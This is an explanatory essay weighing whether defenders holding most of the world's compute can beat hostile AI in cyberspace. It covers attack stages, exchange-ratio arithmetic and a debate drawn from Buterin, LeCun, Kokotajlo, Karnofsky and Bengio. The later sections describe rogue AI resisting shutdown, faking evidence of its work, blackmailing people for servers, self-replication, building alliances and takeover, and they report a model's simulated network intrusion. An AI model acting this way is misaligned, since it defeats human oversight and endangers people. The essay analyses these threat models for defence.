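# Can a majority of the world's compute defend against hostile AI in cyberspace?

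## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute is the computing power that runs AI systems. Analysts count it in chips, usually as equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI processor, or in tokens, the units of text that an AI model reads and writes. The amounts are growing fast. For example, the compute of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by the research institute Epoch AI.

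A compute majority exists when most of the world's computing power runs AI systems that do what people who want to prevent harm intend, under those people's oversight. One hopeful argument about AI risk starts from such a majority. It holds that if hostile AI systems have only a small share of the world's compute, defenders can use their larger share to fix flaws before hostile systems exploit them, and to remove hostile systems that get in. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case for defence in 2025.

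"Hostile AI" here means an AI system that attacks others, either because a person directs it to (misused) or on its own (rogue). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A misused system has the budget of whoever directs it, which may be a state. A rogue system starts without a budget, so it has to steal, earn or quietly divert the chips it runs on. The police can sometimes find and arrest the person directing a misused system, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) counts the threat of prosecution among the things that limit attacks today. With a rogue system, there is nobody to arrest.

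### How an intrusion goes

A gang that wants to extort money from a hospital, for example, begins with reconnaissance, examining the hospital's internet-facing machines to learn what software they run. It might find that one of them has a vulnerability, a flaw in the software or its configuration that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do. The gang then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, the exploit is called a zero-day, and no fix exists.

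The exploit gives the gang its first access, often to an unimportant machine. From there the intruders collect passwords, move to more important machines and leave themselves ways back in. The damage comes last, when they copy the patient records, lock the originals and send their demand. Bengio and colleagues call this sequence the cyberattack chain. An attack by a state on a power grid, or by a rogue AI system seeking more chips, would go through much the same stages.

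Defenders can act at each stage. Before an attack they can harden their systems, above all by finding the flaw first and issuing a patch, a change to the software that removes it. A patch protects only the machines that have installed it, so the hospital stays exposed after the patch comes out until its own staff install it. Once an intruder is inside, the defenders must detect it, for example from an odd login at night or a machine that sends out far more data than usual. They then contain it by cutting off the affected machines, cancelling the stolen passwords and closing every way back in. After that they use backups to restore what they lost.

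Much of this work happens outside the hospital. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the defender and the target are often different parties. One company supplies the antivirus software, another absorbs floods of junk traffic, and software developers write the patches. Governments sometimes break into the attackers' networks to disrupt them.

### Why compute can stand for labour

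Until recently, a small number of skilled people did nearly all of this. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers has limited the number of attacks more than a shortage of weak targets has. They cite a 2017 finding that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average.

AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, can take over a growing part of that work. Bengio and colleagues report that in a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system working without human help found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They also report that in November 2025 an AI developer described an attacker who had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. Finding flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to patch them or to exploit them. Agents don't have to surpass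 the best human experts to change the contest between attackers and defenders. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, names four ways they could be useful (speed, scale, scope and sophistication), any one of which would be enough.

Once an agent can do a job, the same chips can run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates how many human workers those copies could match. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, its leading model at the time, used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on software work that would take a person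 a day, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks the models could already do. In October 2026, Jason Li estimated on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. These estimates are very rough, but they show how either side can use chips as a source of labour.

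More compute also allows more attempts at the same target. Suppose one attempt by an agent has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 65% after ten attempts, 88% after twenty and over 98% after forty. Each further attempt raises the chance by less than the one before.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, shows that this simple curve leaves out differences in difficulty between flaws, some of which a given model may have no chance of finding. In one of the paper's examples, the average chance per attempt is again 10%, but the agent has a 19% chance per attempt of finding each of about half the flaws and no chance of finding the others. It therefore finds no more than 53% of the flaws, however many attempts it makes. So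 a side with more compute but a weaker model may never find some flaws that the other side's model can find. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, raises a similar objection to Buterin, arguing that misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AI systems but not in the most powerful ones.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect a system until somebody confirms the report, writes the patch and gets it installed, and false reports take time away from this work. By the paper's arithmetic, if one proposed finding in a hundred is correct, a checker that accepts 90% of correct findings and only 1% of wrong ones still passes on more false reports than true ones.

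### The exchange ratio

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing the attack. The idea comes from the study of war between states. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. An old rule of thumb for land war, which Lohn repeats, is that the invader needs three times the defender's strength. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though Lohn stresses that experts disagree.

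Here the exchange ratio expresses the balance between attack and defence as the number of units of compute defenders must use to cancel one unit used for attack. Under the land-war rule, the ratio would be one third. A ratio of 5 means that defenders need five times as much compute as attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) generalize the idea in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. The attacker invests *A*, the defender invests *D*, and *F(A, D)* is the degree of success that the attacker can expect. Their "ratio-for-success" is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that reaches a chosen threshold of success, *S\**, against that *D*. This is the exchange ratio when both investments are measured in compute and *S\** is the most success that defenders can tolerate.

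Defined this way, the exchange ratio depends on the threshold for success, since stealing one password takes fewer resources than crippling a country. The ratio is therefore useful only when that threshold is stated. It can also change with the level of spending, so that 5 units may offset 1, while 500 units may more than offset 100 or fail to offset it. Lohn doubts that defining a single offence-defence balance is feasible or even desirable, because people use the term for money spent, damage done, coercion and inconvenience.

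Suppose the exchange ratio, *r*, is 5, so defenders need more than 5 units of compute for every hostile unit. Defenders with 90% of the compute in use have 9 units for every hostile unit and win, but at 80% they have only 4 and lose, despite their large majority. In general, defenders win if the hostile share is below 1/(1 + *r*), so a bare majority is enough only if defence takes no more compute than attack. This threshold is a half at a ratio of 1, a sixth at 5, a little under 5% at 20, and about 1% at 100.

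### The five premises

The hopeful argument can now be set out in full:

1. Compute spent on defence cancels compute spent on attack at some tolerable exchange ratio.
2. Hostile systems hold a smaller share of compute than that ratio allows.
3. The rest of the compute really is on the defenders' side.
4. It acts in time.
5. It acts where the attack falls.

Premises 1 and 2 trade off against each other, because the less compute defence takes, the larger the hostile share that defenders can tolerate. The other three determine how much of the majority's compute counts. "On the defenders' side" has to mean more than "not hostile", because compute used for unrelated work, such as drafting emails, doesn't contribute to defence. If defenders own 90% of all compute and commit half of it to the contest, while the hostile systems commit everything they have, the defenders' advantage falls from 9 to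 1 to 4.5 to 1, and at an exchange ratio of 5 they lose. Compute that runs systems secretly working for the hostile side is worse than uncommitted compute, because it has to be subtracted from the defenders' total and added to the hostile one.

The argument needs a separate premise about time because the exchange ratio doesn't account for it. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow Glaser and Kaufmann in treating the advantage of moving first separately from the cost of attack and defence. Defenders with ten times the compute can still lose if the decisive damage takes an hour and they need a day to notice. But defenders can impose delays and friction on an intruder. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, thinks this could let them gain more from AI than attackers do, though it calls that advantage far from guaranteed.

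Place matters because an attacker can choose a poorly defended target. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government finding that only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor login. If a large technology company uses a thousand agents to find and patch flaws, a water utility that does not install the patches gets little protection from that work.

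### What counts as success

The strictest standard is no intrusions at all, which hardly anyone could meet, with or without a majority of compute. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, repeats a long-standing complaint in the field that defenders must secure every part of a vast surface, while attackers need to succeed only once. Murphy and Stone note that even the technology companies with the strongest security sometimes suffer a successful attack.

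Under a looser standard, defence succeeds if intruders gain no lasting foothold. They get in, but defenders find them, evict them and repair the damage before they can entrench themselves. This standard also changes how defenders spend their money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender commits to a level of spending on discovery and response, and the attacker then reacts. At the lowest attack price in the experiment, the best plan puts all of the additional investment into faster response and none into discovery. Compared with a plan that leaves the speed of response fixed, it cuts expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Nobody has yet shown that real networks behave like the model, but the results are consistent with the idea that when attacks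 are cheap, cutting intrusions short may be a better use of money than trying to prevent them all.

The loosest standard for defense is avoiding catastrophe. Hostile AI may rob companies and shut down hospitals, but it does not cause mass death, disable essential services for long or take control away from humanity. Buterin, writing about engineered pandemics, saw value in "meeting a bar much lower than clean victory for humans", and the same bar can be used in cyberspace.

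The argument is much easier to defend at this last standard. Lohn's list of claims about the balance includes both "attackers only need one success" and "attackers must penetrate all defenses", which can both be true because they apply to attackers with different goals. If any breach is enough, an attacker that tries ten thousand organisations will get into some of them. To cause a catastrophe, it has to get into particular organisations, pass through every stage in each, and stay there long enough to do something that defenders cannot undo, and the majority has another chance to catch it at each step.

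Even so, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI systems capable of taking over the world, leaves open whether offense or defense has the advantage when the threats are existential. The standards are also connected, because an intruder that keeps its foothold in a data centre may be able to run on the chips there, which would increase the hostile share of compute that premise 2 takes to be small.

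## The case that the majority wins

In February 2016 the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun made an early version of the argument in a Facebook post that he marked as not really serious. He suggested that if anyone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a second AI whose only skill and purpose was to destroy it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes the post in full but does not answer this suggestion, because he took it to be the joke.

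LeCun argued that narrow machines already beat people at narrow tasks (he mentioned a $30 toy that wins at chess), so he expected an AI specialised in destroying the general AI to be better at that than the general AI would be at defending itself. The specialist could also put all its power into that one job, while the general AI would need some of its own for taking over the world. He made the comparison "assuming they both have access to the same computational resources". If each has 100 units of compute and the general AI uses 60 for conquest, it has 40 left for self-defence, and the specialist has 2.5 times as much for its attack. If defenders hold most of the world's compute, their advantage is larger still. But the general AI could use all 100 units for hiding and self-defence first, and leave conquest until later.

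By March 2024 LeCun was making the argument in earnest and no longer relied on a specialist. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he predicts that many developers will build intelligent systems and that some will make theirs controllable and safe. If another system goes rogue, he says, people can use the safe ones against it, which he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

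This version depends on LeCun's claim that bad actors won't have better technology than good ones. He expects AI to improve gradually, with no single discovery putting anyone far ahead. He also expects advances to spread fast, because engineers change employers and because knowing that something is possible encourages others to repeat it. He recalls that others reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months. When Fridman brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who got them first, LeCun rejected the comparison. If he is right that the two sides' systems will be about equally good, the side with most of the compute has the advantage because it can run more of them.

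### When both sides gain powers

Buterin (2025) develops the optimistic case much further in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI named Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and almost everyone dies.

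Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but he sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. But the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so technology that people could use to protect themselves must be advancing quickly too. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings by then.

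He sets three conditions for defences like these to work. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all. The leading AI must also be unable to hack every other country's defences and disable them at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition could fail if governments "get lazy" and all depend on one supplier, or hold if they choose locally developed and open-source systems. Only the second condition directly concerns cyberspace, but the other defences depend on it, because an air filter or a virus sensor is useless once an attacker has switched it off.

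### Why software could favour the defender

Buterin thinks the "endgame" in cybersecurity strongly favours defence, and admits that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among experts. Many people, including professionals, think true cybersecurity is a lost cause, and that the best anyone can do is patch quickly and deter attackers by stockpiling vulnerabilities to use against them.

He had explained why in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. If everybody, including attackers, had a tool that could find any bug in any code, software developers would add it to the automatic checks they run whenever they change their code. They would fix whatever it found before releasing the software, so attackers using the same tool would find nothing. Because developers get to use the tool first, they don't need a better tool or a larger budget than the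 attackers.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested why this might hold for software in particular. Once defenders know a program's weakness, they can change the program almost at will, but they can't do the same with the human body, so an engineered disease may keep its advantage for longer.

The argument assumes that defenders have the bug-finding tool too. Buterin concedes that if only an attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find lots of bugs. Checks before release also don't help the large amount of old software already in use. Somebody has to review that code, and its users have to install the patches.

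To support his view of the long run, Buterin extrapolates a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code written with the best techniques. This is weak evidence because he took the trend from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an AI research tool. Even if the rate does fall, longer programs could still contain more bugs. If the rate halves while programs triple in length, the number of bugs rises by half.

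Buterin has better support in the methods developers already use to limit the damage a bug can do. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over can reach little else. Formal verification proves mathematically that code has certain properties. He wants similar methods for chips, with manufacturing processes designed from the start so that others can check the result.

Buterin doesn't expect all bugs to disappear. Some will remain because human intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification and still not do what people wanted. Others will remain because developers of unimportant software would rather add features than improve security. He thinks neither exception applies when the question is whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive". But an intruder can reach a critical system through an unimportant one, so the critical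 system has to be well isolated as well as free of bugs.

Buterin also argues that anyone who accepts the premises of *AI 2027* should expect its AIs to be able to write code without such flaws. The scenario includes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they couldn't do it, he says, superintelligence must be far less powerful than the scenario assumes. But removing every flaw is harder than finding one, so a superintelligence could fail to write flawless code and still be very good at finding flaws to attack.

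### Weaker defenders and deterred attackers

The defender's AI might not have to be as good as the attacker's. Buterin makes this point about persuasion in *My response to AI 2027*. A person facing a superintelligent persuader alone would be in trouble, so he proposes giving them their own AI, only slightly less intelligent, to analyse what the persuader tells them.

Cryptocurrency wallets already do a simple version of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the MetaMask wallet blocks known scam websites, and that another wallet, Rabby, simulates a transaction so the user can see its likely result before approving it. Each program only has to recognise a dangerous step, so it doesn't need to be as capable as the scammer.

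It is less clear that a slightly weaker AI would be enough against hacking. The developer can give it advantages the attacker lacks, such as the original source code and several weeks' head start. But extra time does not help with a flaw that the weaker model could never find. Kokotajlo and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubt that anyone would build the defensive AI in time.

Buterin argues, in a discussion of pandemics, that imperfect defences could deter a hostile AI. An AI that is already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would fail, even partially, could discourage it from attacking. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3 and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. The effects of barriers against hackers can multiply in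 the same way. An intruder with a 50% chance of passing each of four barriers has only about a 6% chance of passing them all, if the barriers don't share a weakness.

Whether this deters an AI depends partly on how much the AI has to lose. Let *W* be the value to the AI of complete success and *S* the value of its present position. If failure means losing everything, an attack is worthwhile only if the probability of success exceeds *S*/*W*. An AI that already has 80% of what it wants needs more than an 80% chance of success, but one that has 5% needs only slightly more than a 5% chance. Deterrence is therefore weakest against a small rogue system that expects its developers to delete it when they find it. A compute majority may make such a system less likely to succeed, but it also leaves it with less to lose.

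### If one actor gets far ahead

Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he was unsure that AI developers would stay level. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, an AI with a 10% lead keeps a 10% lead. If growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. For example, suppose that each AI's power grows at a rate equal to the square of its current power, and that two AIs start at 1 and 1.1. After 0.9 units of time they reach 10 and 110, so the leader is 11 times as powerful as the other. The worst case for Buterin is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that has the same effect as 100 times more compute.

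A majority of the world's chips doesn't guard against a jump in a hostile system's efficiency. If the system has 5% of the chips and finds a way to use them 20 times as efficiently, it can do more work than everyone else put together, at least until others learn the method.

This is why Buterin wants advanced AI to spread. He thinks general opposition to open-weight models and the idea that American laboratories must race to beat China are both riskier in light of his argument, because either could help produce a single dominant actor. He still favours slowing superintelligence down, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and does not conclude that faster progress is good as long as it is open. Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, thinks defenders who are six months behind could still cope, because both a takeover and the defences against it need physical infrastructure that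 takes years to build. Defenders would have less time against an attack that needs only software.

### Outspending the attacker

In Buterin's endgame, developers eventually run out of serious bugs to fix. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (April 2026), the technology writer Drew Breunig considered what would happen if they didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute had just tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had given only to makers of critical software because it was so good at hacking. Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which Breunig priced at roughly $12,500. The institute found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew, up to the largest it tried.

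He concluded from this that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as somebody pays for tokens, the only way to secure a system is to spend more tokens looking for exploits in it than attackers will. Under this rule, the side that spends more wins, even if the other side is more clever.

He compared this to proof of work, the method that secures Bitcoin. Computers on its network compete to add the next batch of transactions by guessing numbers, and their chance of winning depends on how much computing they do. To rewrite past transactions, a cheat would normally need more computing power than all the honest participants combined. Bitcoin therefore relies on an honest majority of computing power, much as the hopeful argument about AI does.

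Cheaper tokens wouldn't change the outcome, because attackers would pay less for them too. Breunig expects the cost of security to follow the market value of an exploit. If attackers can sell one for $1 million, they may spend almost that much looking for it, so the developer has to spend more. He expects hardening to become a separate stage of software development, after coding and review, in which agents search for exploits until the budget runs out.

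Breunig says the rule holds only if models don't reach diminishing returns, and the test he relies on can't show whether they will. It measured how well models broke into a simulated network, not how many new flaws they could find in software that its developer had already searched thoroughly. Returns may well diminish sooner in such software, because each flaw the developer fixes leaves fewer for anyone else to find.

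If the rule holds, how much compute defenders need depends on whether they share their code. Suppose attackers have 10 units of compute and can aim them all at any one of 100 companies. If every company has written its own software, each must use more than 10 units to be safe. That is more than 1,000 units in total, or 99% of the compute held by both sides. If all 100 companies use the same software, a little over 10 units protects them all, so the defenders need only a bare majority.

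Breunig therefore thinks that open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, remains critically important. After attackers tampered with widely used packages, some programmers began to argue that companies should have AI agents write replacements. Breunig replies that if the large companies that rely on a package pay to secure it, it will probably be safer than anything a smaller company can afford to secure alone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, agrees that this makes open-source libraries more valuable, because all their users benefit from the tokens spent securing them.

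But as Breunig points out, a flaw in shared software is also worth more to attackers, so they will spend more to find it. In the example, a single exploit would now work against all 100 companies. Defenders may still have the advantage, because rival attackers usually keep their discoveries secret and repeat each other's searches, while defenders can publish a patch for everyone.

### Hardening and hunting

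LeCun wants good AI systems to go after bad ones, while Breunig wants defenders to make their own software harder to attack. Buterin calls these two strategies "hunt down all the wolves" and "armor the sheep", and wants more of the second.

If Buterin is right about the endgame, the search for flaws eventually ends, and hardening does not need a compute majority. The work then depends on how much code there is to check, not on how much compute the attackers have. If it takes 1,000 units of compute to find every serious flaw in a country's essential software, a defender with 1,000 units is safe even from an attacker with 10,000, provided the defender has a good enough bug-finder early enough. Hardening needs a majority only if the search never ends, as under Breunig's rule, and even then the size of the majority needed depends on how much code the defenders share.

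Hunting hostile agents is different because they can multiply and fight back. Suppose there are *H* hostile agents, each making *g* new copies a day, and *D* defending agents, each able to find and remove *c* hostile agents a day. The hostile population shrinks only if *cD* is greater than *gH*, so the defenders need more than *g*/*c* agents for every hostile one. If each hostile agent makes one copy a day and a defending agent takes five days to remove one, the defenders need more than five times as many agents. If all agents use the same amount of compute, that means more than five-sixths of the compute in the contest. Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents in the wild, but the calculation shows why defenders need to outnumber the agents they hunt and why a bare majority may not be enough. It leaves out hostile agents that the defenders can't find.

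Hardening leaves the hostile system running, so it can go on collecting chips and money and look for somebody with worse defences. Kokotajlo objects that defenders sometimes have to hunt the system down, just as societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than by giving everyone body armour.

Buterin worries about the power that hunting requires. Somebody would have to watch everyone's computers to find every hostile system, and he doesn't think such surveillance is workable in a world without a single dominant power, since rival states would see it as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Defenders can avoid both problems by hunting only inside their own networks, where they already have the right to look. This removes intruders from their own machines but doesn't reach hostile systems running on chips elsewhere.

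## The case that a minority is enough

If defenders can't reach a hostile system, it can prepare another attack. Pessimists think such a system could win with a small share of the world's compute, and that giving the defenders more compute might do little to stop it.

### One success is enough

The pessimists' most familiar argument is that attackers need to succeed only once. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin call this the "many-to-one" problem in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. Likewise, *The dual-use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can guarantee that defensive AI finds every path before the attacker does, or that it defends everyone.

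Defenders usually layer their protections so that one catches what another misses. Barten and Martin argue that layers in many fields are useless if an attacker can take over by winning in just one, such as hacking or manipulating people. They call this the "single domain theorem", and it is true almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether victory in any one field would be enough, and they leave open how strong an AI would have to be in that field. They rate cyberspace as moderately favourable to attackers today and biology as strongly so, but describe these ratings as speculative.

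The argument also depends on failure having no consequences for the attacker. An intruder with about a 6% chance of passing four barriers on one route has a 48% chance of getting through at least once if it can try ten such routes. But if each failure gives the defenders an even chance of finding the attacker and shutting it down for good, its chance of ever succeeding is only 12%, however many routes it has. A criminal gang can keep trying after failures if its country won't prosecute it, but a rogue AI that has to stay hidden risks being shut down each time it fails, at least until it has copies that the defenders can't reach.

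Barten and Martin add that defenders have to obey the law. The people who operate a defensive AI are liable for what it does, while a hostile AI can spread to any server it manages to hack, steal money and hire people with it. They consider what different organisations could lawfully do with a defensive AI:

- A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can do little outside them.
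- The police have wider powers, but only on their own territory and only after somebody breaks the law.
- An army or a secret service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- An AI that runs the state could do whatever the constitution allows, but the public might not accept one.

The owner of a dangerous AI may also refuse to believe it is dangerous, or may want it to take over. In that case, perhaps only the police could act.

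These limits reduce the compute that counts towards the majority. A company's million chips are of little use against a hostile system on somebody else's servers if the company has no right to touch that system. But the law also helps defenders. Barten and Martin acknowledge that defenders may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities, and that they don't have to hide. Governments could also give defenders wider powers, although those powers might themselves become a threat.

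### Better AI against more AI

Comparing the two sides' compute makes sense only if both get about as much useful work from each chip. Kokotajlo doubts that they would, so he wants the most powerful AIs to always be aligned ones. He accepts that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular takeover plan, such as one using a bioweapon, if it prepared countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects AI to improve so fast that friendly AIs six months behind would probably lose. The leading AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures.

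He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had aligned AIs. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects the extra time and money needed to align an AI (the "alignment tax") to set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson thinks six months matter little compared with the years that construction takes. He added in his reply to Kokotajlo that if Buterin is right about defence, people should be much happier with a world in which only one laboratory solves alignment. If Buterin is right, that is also a reason not to merge all the laboratories into a single project.

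They disagree partly about how much can change in six months. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft takeoff" as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, six months would bring 5 to 50 years of industrial progress. A nineteenth-century navy could probably have coped with being 5 years behind, but one 50 years behind might have sent wooden ships against steel ones.

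Kokotajlo's views on such leads have changed. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued against the view that coalitions of slightly weaker AIs would hold back the leader, but a few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

Davidson's point about construction times also helps the defenders only if they know they are in a fight. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the US government trusts the leading AI, so it approves the factories and robots that the AI needs. Kokotajlo argues that even if France, for example, made its power grid and networks unhackable, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested that governments might buy military AI from several companies so that no single system controlled the whole army, but he worried that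 all those systems might be misaligned at once.

In cyberspace, construction times matter mainly after a break-in. An AI that has broken into thousands of networks still depends on chips, electricity, and people or robots to maintain the hardware. Davidson's reply is therefore stronger if the defenders' goal is to avoid a catastrophe than if it is to keep intruders out.

In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly. This could give careful companies time to do the extra work that alignment requires without falling behind.

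### Defences that nobody builds

Even if both sides have equally good technology, as LeCun expects, the defenders may not use theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, although he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. He addressed people who think defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI because AI will improve gradually. He asked them where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some people develop in conversations with chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even a disaster may not make people act. After Covid-19, he said, the world did not shut down gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more dangerous to study them.

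Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, showing who would build the defences and when. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble with the AI advisers meant to protect people from superhuman persuasion. He thought nobody could build them until 2028, and by then the leading company's AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried. Kokotajlo agreed that slower progress would leave more time for defences.

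Chatbot delusions are weak evidence about cybersecurity, where many organisations already pay for protection. Newman estimates in *Cybersecurity and AI* that cyberattacks and cybersecurity cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Barten and Martin point out that the field has its own experts, who may adopt AI wherever they find it useful. By giving Mythos Preview only to makers of critical software, Anthropic also gave defenders the kind of head start that Yudkowsky doubts they will get.

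Newman's objection is stronger when applied to installing defences. He expects AI to improve cyberdefence, but sees structural problems in how organisations develop, deploy and manage their systems. Suppose that developers get a new bug-finding tool six weeks before attackers do, and release every patch on the first day. A hospital that takes thirteen weeks to install the patches is still exposed for seven weeks. With more compute, the developers could find flaws faster, but the hospital's staff would still have to test the patches and find a time to restart its machines.

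### Growing from a small start

A hostile system that starts with a small share of the world's compute may be able to gain more. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to defeat them if there were enough AIs. Training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Karnofsky assumes that AI able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the compute used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

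Hostile AIs would also need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs.

Some people object that if many companies and governments have AI, they will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs join forces against humans, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. His scenario assumes that people consistently build AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, so most AI compute is hostile from the start. His argument therefore shows how badly things could go without an aligned majority, but it doesn't show that a hostile minority could beat one.

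A minority can still grow in the ways Karnofsky describes, but its share of compute rises only if it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose hostile systems start with 1% of all compute and double their compute every month. If the defenders' compute stays the same, the hostile share takes a little over four months to pass a sixth, the most defenders can tolerate at an exchange ratio of 5. If the defenders also double their compute every month, the hostile share stays at 1%. Defenders can also rent chips and improve their software, and they start with far more money and chips. Karnofsky himself thinks a world with few AIs could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single hostile AI copying itself would have little competition for servers.

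A minority can also grow by winning allies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) writes that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million people. For the final assault on its capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used such cases to argue that an AI would not need more strength than the rest of the world combined, since it could start with one rival and use what it gained against the next.

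Matthew Barnett objected that the Spanish won mainly because disease had devastated the local population. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but took this back after reading three long histories. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of a plague. Kokotajlo had looked less closely at failed expeditions. When asked about them after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, but he didn't know the full record elsewhere.

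The history is also weaker evidence that a small minority can win alone than it first appears. By the final battle, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army, and the whole army may have been as large as the Aztec one. He won because many of the empire's subjects and neighbours joined him. A compute majority could likewise lose if its members changed sides or stayed out of the fight.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, disputes the claim that if everyone had a human-level AI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that a well-meaning owner doesn't guarantee a well-behaved AI. An AI with a harmless goal may still seek power or resist being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. He also thinks it far from certain that a majority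 of good AIs would defeat a rogue minority, or that people would discover countermeasures in time.

The rogue AIs could also choose their weapon, and Bengio thinks it might be a disease. Human armies seldom use biological weapons, mainly because the disease could infect their own side, but that wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. A minority that is losing in cyberspace could therefore still win by releasing a pathogen. More compute for finding software flaws could make the attack harder to prepare, for instance by keeping intruders out of laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order, but it wouldn't stop a pathogen after its release. Bengio thinks the outcome depends on the balance between offence and defence, and he doesn't claim that the minority would win. He thinks people should try to find countermeasures whatever the balance is.

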